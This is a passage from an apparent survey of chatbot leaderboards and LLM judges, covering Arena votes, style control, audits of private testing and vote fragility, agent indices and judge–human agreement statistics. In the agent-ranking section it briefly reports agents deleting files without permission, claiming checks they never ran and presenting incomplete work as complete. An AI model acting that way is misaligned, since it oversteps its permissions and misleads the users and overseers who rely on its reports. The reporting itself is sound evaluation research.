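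To see what these differences imply for choosing a model, Fradkin and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and had ten models answer 4,916 prompts. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline because it had the highest average value. Choosing the answer that the average user would like best on each prompt beat the baseline 54% of the time. Also accounting for the individual user's tastes raised this to 65%, even though the chosen models had lower benchmark scores on average, 63 against 70. If each user had to use one model for every prompt, 53% would be better off with a model other than Gemini.

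Part of the gain came from having ten answers to pick from. Using knowledge of the user to pick from ten Gemini answers already gave a win rate of 61%. Telling Gemini in plain words what the user liked gave a win rate of 68% on a smaller set of 100 prompts, but much of that depended on a preference for links, which the model scores as a benefit whether or not they work.

These win rates are predictions from the estimated tastes, and nobody voted on the newly generated answers. The spread of tastes is also uncertain, because Arena's data link few votes to the same person. The program infers the spread from the pattern of choices across many battles, so it can't distinguish two users with opposite tastes from one user who wants a table today and none tomorrow. If tastes change that quickly, knowing a user's history helps less than the simulations suggest. The accuracy scores also contain errors.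 A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put answers in the same low, middle or high band as the first 81% of the time, and agreed least about the middle band.

Even so, the study gives strong reason to doubt that one set of style coefficients, or one strength score per model, describes how individual users choose. If its estimates are roughly right, a developer who adds tables to raise the average win rate will make answers worse for about two in five users.

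### Reasons that users give for choosing a report

Asking users is a more direct way to find out why an answer won. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an arena for agents that analyse data. A user uploads a data set with a question and chooses one model, and the platform picks another. Both models write and run code and produce a full report, and the user votes without knowing which model wrote which report. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

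Voters could tick reasons from a short list, and did so in 1,751 comparisons. "More complete" was the most common, at 60.9%, followed by "More accurate" at 48.5% and "Better charts" at 31.8%. Only 11.1% ticked "Faster". Sun and colleagues also rated the models separately for each reason, using only the votes where it was ticked. GPT-5.6 Sol led for accuracy, while Claude Opus 5 led for completeness and charts. These separate ratings are more useful to a developer than a single rating. However, voters' stated reasons may not show what influenced them, since a user who ticks "More accurate" may have judged accuracy by how professional the report looked.

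The measured features partly match the stated reasons. Sun and colleagues added nine of them to a Bradley–Terry model, including running time, words, pages, figures and tables. An increase of one standard deviation in figures went with 1.68 times the odds of winning, compared with 1.58 times for tables and 1.59 times for running time. More words went with 1.28 times the odds when words were the only feature, but 0.81 times when all nine were in the model. The interval around the second estimate ran from 0.52 to 1.26, so it's unclear whether extra words help or hurt.

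Longer runs presumably win more votes because the agent does more work in them, and some of that work improves the report in ways that the other eight features don't capture. Nobody would expect an agent to win more votes just by pausing for five minutes before it delivers its report. The coefficients for figures and bold text could likewise reflect unmeasured improvements in the report, though this is less obvious. Users also have limited patience. When they stopped a run because they already had the rival report, they did so within ten minutes in 80.6% of cases.

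MiMo V2.6 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna also served as LLM judges for 500 of the pairs, and each agreed with the human vote 66% to 67% of the time. Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 models by each judge's choices, and these rankings had correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the ranking from users' votes on the same pairs. The judges favoured the agent that had made more tool calls, such as running a piece of code, more often than users did (67.9% against 60.6%), and their explanations stressed validation and statistical support. Users were more likely than the judges to favour the report with more figures (69.7% against 56.7%) and the one with more pages (68.9% against 57.6%).

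The last two differences are less reliable than they look. Across all 2,038 votes, the report with more figures won 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages won 50.4%. A random sample of 500 should come much closer to those percentages, so either the sample was unusual or the two analyses measured figures and pages differently. If the percentages for all votes are right, users have no preference for reports with more pages, although the report with more words won 68.3% of the time.

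Sun and colleagues also looked at 37 pairs in which the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, and the users in only 41%. This fits the idea that good charts can outweigh errors for users. But the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, so their votes were likely to favor it. The users knew their own data and may sometimes have been right. Someone with expertise in statistics would have to check the 37 pairs to establish which reports were more correct.

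### When extra length is the quality

Studies like these can mislead even when their measurements and arithmetic are correct. In an invented example, 100 users ask how to get a refund for a cancelled flight. A complete answer explains where to send the claim and is twice as long as an incomplete one. Users want complete answers and don't care about length. Model P gives complete answers more often than model Q.

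| Answers | Battles | Wins for P | Wins for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P complete, Q incomplete | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| P incomplete, Q complete | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Both complete or both incomplete | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| All battles | 100 | 62 | 38 |

Without style control, P leads by 400 × log₁₀(62/38), or about 85 points. Style control adds a length variable z to the statistical model, equal to +1 when P's answer is longer, −1 when Q's is longer, and 0 when they are equally long. The longer answer wins at odds of four to one whichever AI model wrote it, and equally long answers split the votes evenly. A length coefficient of ln 4, or about 1.39, with equal strengths for P and Q therefore reproduces every row of the table exactly, so P's lead disappears even though P really is more helpful.

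If the extra text were instead padding and voters simply liked long answers, the table could be identical, but the equal ratings would be right. The regression uses only lengths and votes, so it can't distinguish these two explanations. More battles would only narrow the confidence intervals.

LMSYS acknowledged this problem in the original post, giving the example that setting out the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. One remedy is to measure quality and include it in the model. Fradkin and colleagues included a measure of accuracy, and length still had a large association with votes. But they told their judge to ignore helpfulness, so an answer about refunds could score 10 for accuracy without saying where to send the claim. Longer answers might therefore still have won votes because they were more complete.

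Formatting may also be part of an answer's quality. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which cues such as headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they read. Those studies used teaching materials rather than chatbots' answers, but headings probably make long answers easier to use too. Better models also tend to present their answers better. In a simpler version of Fradkin and colleagues' statistical model, the advantage associated with ten more points on a benchmark index fell by about half after they added style and accuracy. Style control could therefore remove some of what makes a strong model good.

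Style control can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for features that someone thought to measure. Some newer methods use a program to search for these features. A control for length and formatting would not reduce the advantage a model gains by flattering users in short, plain paragraphs.

### What imperfect control is good for

Defenders of style control can accept all of this and still reply that the raw ranking doesn't show how much of a model's position is associated with headings and bold type. On Compar:IA's votes, Mistral Large 2512 ranks third before the adjustment for formatting and 24th after it. Training a model to use more bold text is also much easier than teaching it more facts. If the association is even partly causal, a ranking without any control gives developers an easy way to climb. Benchmarks that use LLM judges correct for length for similar reasons.

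This is a good argument for publishing an adjusted ranking, but a weaker one for replacing the raw ranking with it. The gap between Mistral's two positions shows that its rank depends on formatting. That dependence is a bias only if the formatting didn't help readers, and the votes can't show whether it did. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which warns readers about the effect of formatting without claiming that either ranking is the true one.

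Which ranking is more useful depends on the product. A company whose customers will read formatted answers on a screen, as Arena's voters do, has reason to look at the raw ranking. For a voice assistant, bold type and headings are useless, so the ranking adjusted for formatting is probably the better guide.

A developer can't learn from either ranking whether to add headings. That requires showing users the same content with or without headings, assigned at random, and counting the votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of this kind, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them two years later.

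## Audits of voters, entrants and rank stability

A gap between two models on a leaderboard can also have causes that, unlike length and headings, are not part of the answers, such as the number of versions a company tested beforehand or a few unusual votes. The most detailed audit of such causes led to a public dispute with Arena.

### Private tests and unequal access to data

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 battles from the live site in early 2025 to find unreleased models running under code names. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles.

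Providers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish a score only for the version they released. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

The platform also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. At their peak, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of a day's battles, while the start-up Reka never got above 3.3%. A provider that serves its own model receives every prompt users send to it, so more battles give it more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the platform's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 29.7%.

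To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena battles. GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the platform. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain didn't carry over to general knowledge. Some prompts also recur, and 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts that reached Cohere appeared again word for word in January.

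Retiring models can also distort the ranking of those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models had only 47 entries. They simulated the effect with four invented models. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% on another. When D retired before the second type became common, B kept its early wins, avoided the later losses and ended up ranked too high. They chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that the distortion is possible but not how large it is on Arena.

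### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company tests two identical versions of a model whose true rating is 1200. Because each test has a limited number of votes, it gives either 1190 or 1210, with equal probability. One test gives 1200 on average. But the better of the two results is 1210 in three of the four equally likely cases, so if the company publishes only the better one, it will report 1205 on average.

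More versions make the inflation larger. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest score among N identical versions will be too high by c × σ on average, where c is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. In November 2026 a model with 4,255 votes had a 95% interval of ±10 points, which implies a σ of about 5. Because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, it would be about 10.5 after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

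| Identical versions tested | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 16 points | 9 points |
| 27 | 21 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 24 points | 14 points |

These are large numbers near the top of the rankings. On the November leaderboard, an extra 21 points would have moved the tenth-place model to second.

Singh and colleagues reported a much larger effect from their own simulation, about 100 points for ten versions, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena replied that the size of the effect came from a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Arena is right about the 100-point figure, because a gain that large from ten versions would require a σ of 65, far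 more than chance produces after a few thousand votes.

The two sides also disagreed about a real test, in which Cohere entered the same small model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the scores were not meaningfully different because their confidence intervals overlapped. With intervals of about ±21, chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. But Arena's reply doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from such chance differences.

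The inflation shrinks if the platform keeps collecting votes after the release. An excess of 21 points from 1,000 test votes falls to about 10 after 1,000 new votes and to about 2 after 9,000. Excluding the test votes from the rating would remove the excess immediately.

Voters can also like some versions of a model more than others. Arena argued that helping a company find its best version is part of what a good benchmark does. That is reasonable as long as the public gets the version voters liked. In April 2025 it turned out that Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 Maverick was a special version. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025). Arena then added the public version and released more than 2,000 of the special version's battles.

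### What Arena disputed and what it changed

Arena also denied favouritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would state explicitly that every provider may test several versions. Smaller providers may well not have known this before.

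On data access, Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of its statistics, whereas the audit had put them at 8.8%. The gap was mostly a difference of definition, as Singh and colleagues' published figures are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together. Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often and said it did so to give users a better experience.

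Arena's last objection was to the training experiment, which Singh and colleagues had summarised as a 112% relative gain on Arena-Hard. Arena pointed out that this benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes. The experiment therefore can't show how many rating points a company would gain on the live leaderboard, but it's still good evidence that training on Arena data helps with prompts like Arena's.

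Some of the rules have since changed. In 2025, Arena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Under its April 2026 policy, the score of any model tested before release stays "preliminary" until there are enough fresh votes, but no number is given. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models. However, its reweighting of frequent pairs can't make up for comparisons that a retired model never had.

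The audit's first two recommendations were to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time. The 2026 policy contains neither rule. Providers privately receive results and conversation data for unreleased models, and can withdraw a model during the test. Readers of the leaderboard can't tell whether a new model was the only version tested or the best of thirty.

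### Two votes at the top

Even with one honest entry per company, first place can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes from a set of Chatbot Arena data, 0.003% of the total, changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both of the removed votes, the new leader had lost to a much weaker model. The prompts were a question about how to make Python classes that others could install and a request for C++ projects that would look good on a student's CV.

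Upsets like these have the most influence because the Bradley–Terry model lowers a loser's strength in proportion to how likely it was to win. In an invented example, a model with 4,000 battles against mostly similar opponents loses one that it had a 95% chance of winning. Removing that loss raises its rating by about 0.2 points, and removing two such losses raises it by about 0.4. So two votes can reverse the order only when the leaders are almost level, and the confidence intervals already show that such a small gap is meaningless. The result is a good reason to ignore which of several nearly equal models ranks first, but it doesn't show that the whole ranking is fragile.

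The ratings are calculated without using the prompts, so nothing about Python or C++ explains why one GPT-4 ranked above the other. Other votes between the same models, with the same results, could have had the same effect.

Someone could also cast votes to manipulate the ranking. Hiding the models' names protects the ranking only if voters can't work out which model wrote an answer, and security researchers have shown that they often can. An attacker who recognises a model can vote for it every time, or against a rival. If two models are nearly tied, changing their order this way takes little effort. The votes would look like real preferences in the data, even though the attacker never compared the answers.

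### Who votes and what they ask

Little is known about the voters. In its FAQ, Arena describes them as a global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions. A model could gain several places because the mix of voters changed, and an outsider would have difficulty noticing.

Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the platform introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. Such shifts favour models that are good at the growing languages.

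Singh and colleagues also think software developers are overrepresented among the users, which would explain the many puzzles and mathematics problems. They cite a released set of 33,000 conversations that includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. At the time, the platform limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so users could not paste in a long report and ask for a summary.

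Voters may also miss errors. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them, which it attributes to users rewarding answers that look competent. Surge sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. A reviewer's disagreement with a vote on a travel question may also only reflect different taste. The percentage is therefore a poor estimate of how often voters are wrong.

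### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses in September 2025. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users, according to Arena, and its sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million. Constantin notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. In October Arena raised another $200 million, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

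Some of the companies that pay Arena also have models on its leaderboard. This gives Arena a reason to keep large providers happy, although none of the audits shows that it has changed a score for a customer. Outsiders can't fully check whether it has, because Arena releases only part of its data.

Constantin describes the paid service as detailed performance analytics drawn from the platform's users. A paying company may therefore learn where its model loses and what users disliked, while the public mainly gets a rating.

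### From votes to agent sessions

In 2026 Arena began to rank models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web and running code. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 such tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research. Users work with one agent at a time, so the ranking comes from pointwise evaluation rather than votes between two answers.

The platform assigns a model to each session at random and measures what happens. In simplified form,

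effect of model A = average outcome with A − average outcome across all models

If users marked 62% of A's tasks as successful and the average across models was 55%, A's effect would be +7 percentage points. Because the assignment is random, easier tasks or more generous users can't account for the difference, except by chance.

Arena first measured five outcomes. Users could mark a task as a success or failure, and a second measure counted praise and complaints in their messages. "Steerability" recorded whether the agent carried out a correction. The other two measured how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist. A revised index, introduced in November, has four outcomes: task completion, praise against complaint, steerability and reliability in running commands.

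Separate scores for each measure give some idea of why a model leads. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 overall, but only 4 points ahead on task completion, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first. So most of Fable's lead seems to come from the other three measures. A buyer who cares only about finished tasks might not want to pay Fable's median cost of $33.11 per task when Opus costs $8.60.

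Random assignment doesn't protect all of these measures equally. Arena first defined steerability and recovery to apply only after something had gone wrong. A strong model that makes mistakes only on hard tasks could therefore look worse at correcting them than a weak model that also fails on easy tasks. Task completion has a different weakness, because it depends on what the user notices. Arena found that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as complete, and a user who is misled will probably mark the task as a success.

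The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced in October 2026, records some of these hidden faults. It compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. Even leading models had deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they never did. These are specific acts that hardly anyone would consider good.

For agents, the newer measures explain more than votes do. They identify some of what the models do differently and, in the clearest cases, whether the difference is a fault. They explain the user's verdict less well, because random assignment shows that the choice of model changed the outcome but not which part of the agent's work changed it.

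Chat answers offer less to measure than agent sessions because they contain only text, while a session also includes events such as failed commands and deleted files. In July 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account along with votes, so a model that names the wrong river when suggesting an afternoon in Lisbon could now rank lower. The developer still couldn't identify that error from the model's position alone.

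## Agreement between LLM judges and people

A new model needs thousands of votes before Arena can rate it precisely, and developers often want to compare versions much sooner. They can run an LLM judge on a fixed set of prompts instead. The usual argument for trusting the judge is that it agrees with people. The measured agreement depends on which measure is used, which models are compared and who gave the human verdicts.

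### How a judge evaluation runs

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) divide a judge's prompt into three parts, which define the judge's role, the rubric (the criteria for a good answer), and the form of the reply. In their prompt, they list correctness and helpfulness as criteria and instruct the judge to ignore length. The judge must write one or two sentences of justification, followed by a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

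A program adds the user's request and either one answer, for a pointwise evaluation, or two, for a pairwise one.

Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so evaluators usually run each pairwise comparison twice, with the order reversed. Under the cautious rule that Zheng and colleagues adopted, an answer wins only if the judge chooses it both times, and any other result is a tie. Current models still need this rule. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five models judge 4,000 Arena battles in both orders and found that the two results matched in 78.5% to 89.4% of battles, depending on the judge.

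The program then combines the verdicts, most simply into a win rate:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

If each tie counts as half a win, a model with 260 wins, 60 ties and 180 losses on 500 prompts has a win rate of 290/500, or 58%. Most pairwise benchmarks compare each model with one fixed baseline to avoid comparing every pair of models.

### The benchmarks that set the pattern

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, a model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scored each of a model's 160 answers out of 10, and the model's overall score was the average.

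For each of 805 instructions, AlpacaEval's judge, which is based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a model could raise this number. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of the time against its own ordinary answers. When they told it to be concise, it won only 22.9%. They then fitted a formula with a separate term for length:

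P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ))

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in length counts for less. γ is the instruction's difficulty, and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this model compared with the baseline. To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets d to zero and averages the formula over all 805 instructions.

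After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The rank correlation with Arena's leaderboard increased from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could explain an increase of that size (p = 0.07). The method resembles style control and, like it, can't distinguish padding from useful detail.

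The third design, Arena-Hard, came from the team behind Chatbot Arena (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*). They started with 200,000 prompts from the platform, used GPT-4 Turbo to check each one for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving, and selected 500 demanding prompts. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the model's answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale. It compares each pair in both orders, so evaluating a model takes 1,000 verdicts, which cost about $20.

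In their main comparison, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 93.2% between Arena-Hard's ranking and Arena's ranking from human votes. The correlation was 98.6% when they applied style control to both the judge's verdicts and the votes. They also showed that a benchmark can have a high rank correlation with Arena without separating models well. MT-Bench's correlation was 89.9%, but its scores separated only 22.6% of the pairs of models by more than the margin of error.

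Researchers still use all three sets of prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) uses them to compare newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The current Arena-Hard v2.0 has 500 difficult prompts and 250 for creative writing. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), developers in health care now also use judges to score answers against criteria that experts wrote.

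The choice of baseline matters. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, using each model in turn as the baseline. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst baseline. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, it beat every other model, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the others compared.

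Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the 22 rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with the ranking that the same judge produced by comparing every pair of models. Their average tau with Arena's human ranking was only 0.48. Li and colleagues had found 0.80 for the original Arena-Hard, but the models, prompts and judge have all changed, so it's hard to say what caused the drop.

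### What the agreement figures measure

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and the person give the same verdict. If both chose between two answers by tossing a coin, they would agree half the time, so 60% agreement is a poor result. If they could also declare a tie and picked among the three options at random, they would agree only a third of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the chance agreement, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa does the same for more than two raters.

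Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

D_observed is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_expected is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size. Suppose a vote for A counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a vote for B as −1. The interval version of alpha squares the differences, so opposite votes count as four times as much disagreement as a tie and a vote for either answer.

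A correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a person gives three answers 3, 4 and 5 points and a judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the interval alpha is 0.55 because the judge always scores one point lower. The choice of measure therefore affects which judges pass a test. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on kappa.

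Many of the correlations that benchmarks report compare rankings of models, which can hide much larger disagreements over individual battles. In this invented example, users and a judge compare three models in 100 battles per pair. Both prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 60 votes to 40, so both rank the models A, B, C, and tau is 1. The table shows the 100 battles between A and B.

| | Judge chooses A | Judge chooses B | Total |
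|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses A | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| User chooses B | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The user and the judge agree in 52 of the 100 battles. Chance alone would produce the same agreement when each chooses A 60% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), so kappa is 0. This could happen if A is more often accurate and more often well formatted, but the two advantages don't tend to occur in the same answers, and users vote only on accuracy while the judge chooses only on formatting. The judge would then be good enough for choosing a model, but it couldn't be used to explain individual votes.

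### From GPT-4 to current judges

The best-known agreement figures come from the MT-Bench study. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while two people agreed with each other on 81%.

Those figures leave out ties and every comparison in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was reversed. With these cases included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Excluding them makes a judge that often gives ties or inconsistent verdicts look much better than it is. On Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-3.5's agreement was 83% without ties but 54% with them.

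The six models also ranged in ability from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Today's leading models are much closer in ability than those six were, so the 85% agreement rate is a poor guide to how often a judge would agree with people about them.

Kreutzer and colleagues ran a harder test. They took 200 pairs of answers in each of the 18 non-English languages that had more than 200 prompts in a released set of Arena battles. They had four models judge the pairs and measured agreement with the users' votes using the interval version of alpha.

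| Judge | Average alpha | Languages in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 6 |
| Command A | 0.26 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 | 5 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.20 | 1 |

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with 64% of Arena votes, ties included. A similar correction for chance turns that into about 0.46. The comparison is rough, but agreement in these languages seems clearly lower. Weak judges may not be the only reason. Each battle has only one user's vote, so nobody knows how often a second user would have agreed with the first.

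Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that the best judge depends on the language. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. An alpha computed from 200 pairs has a margin of error of very roughly ±0.14, which is larger than the gap between any two judges' average scores. Three almost equally good judges would split the first places across languages in much the same way as these did.

Fu and Liu tested whether a judge's verdict depends on the language of the answer. They gave five judges the same material in parallel translations, covering five tasks and 25 languages in all. Every answer was a correct reference answer, so an ideal judge would have accepted all of them. Agreement between languages, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged about 0.3.

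That average is hard to interpret, because kappa can be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same. On one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and its kappa was only 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. The mathematics results are more worrying. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct solutions with a kappa of 0.24, so its verdicts on the same solution in two languages would have differed about one time in five.

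### The strongest results of 2026

Han and Kim's study, which appeared in November, used newer judges and had a human vote for every battle. It covered nine models, which form 36 pairs. The last column of the table counts the pairs that the judge and the voters ranked in opposite order.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
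| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku show the same pattern as the invented example, but in a milder form. They rank the models almost as voters do, but agree with them only weakly on single battles. Han and Kim excluded battles that users called a tie, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement, which lowers all the kappas somewhat.

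An LLM judge can often be wrong on single verdicts and still rank models correctly if its errors are as likely to help one model as another, because they cancel out. If it favours particular models, more verdicts only make the wrong result more certain. Users clearly preferred one model in 23 pairs. With 25 verdicts per pair, Flash-Lite and Haiku reliably reproduced that preference in 22 of them, while users needed 50 or more votes in eight pairs. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to reproduce it reliably in eight pairs and Luna in 16.

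The two largest Claude models agreed with Arena's voters less than the small one, Haiku, did. Han and Kim take this to mean that Haiku's preferences are closer to the voters', not that its verdicts are more correct.

Developers without human votes often check a judge against a second judge from another company, but this check helped little. Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring Haiku to confirm Luna's conclusions removed most of the wrong ones, but left a conclusion for only eight pairs. Without votes, a developer can't know whether a second judge is usually right, like Haiku, or often wrong, like Luna.

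Han and Kim also cite an analysis by Arena's own team, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a taste that users don't have, or many votes may be careless or idiosyncratic. Because each battle has only one vote, the analysis can't distinguish these explanations.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines data in which several people rated each item. The items were short summaries of code, programmers' notes on changes to code, and pieces of code rated for readability. Researchers usually compare an LLM judge with the median of the human ratings, but compare the humans only with one another. This favours the judge, because a median is less erratic than a single person's rating.

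GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 with the raters' median when judging how well a note explains the reason for a change. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the others, the alpha was higher, at 0.78. This is a fairer comparison than the raters' alpha among themselves, which was only 0.69 and makes GPT-4 seem better than people. They applied the fairer test to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on nine combinations of material and criterion, and all three models did worse than a person on all nine.

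A good agreement figure holds only for the people who supplied the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. The scores of one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers weren't rating at random, since each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. The experts had seen one another's scores before a second round of rating, so the procedure may explain part of the gap.

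### The same verdict on different grounds

A judge can often agree with voters while using different criteria. Suppose voters always choose the more accurate of two answers and a judge always chooses the longer one. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 85 of 100 battles, the judge will agree with the voters 85% of the time, which is how often GPT-4 agreed with people in 2023.

Before its length correction, AlpacaEval's ranking of models already had a correlation of 0.94 with Arena's, although telling a model to write more could raise its win rate by 14 percentage points. Users like longer answers too, but Dubois and colleagues found that developers could exploit the LLM judge's preference for length in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

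Training a judge on votes doesn't solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues tried this early on, training a small model, Vicuna-13B, on Arena data. Such data don't include the reasons for the votes, so training rewards the model for picking the answer the user chose, however it reaches that choice. In the Lisbon example, a judge that predicted every vote correctly would choose B even though B gets the river wrong, and its choice would explain no more than the user's vote does.

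A researcher could still use a perfect predictor by deleting the custard tart from answer B and checking whether the predicted vote changed. But a predictor that is accurate on ordinary answers may fail on edited ones.

A judge's stated reasons can seem right to people without explaining how they voted. When people in the MT-Bench study had voted differently from GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may well have noticed things they had missed, but its reasons can't explain their original votes, which went the other way.

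### The case for judges with explicit criteria

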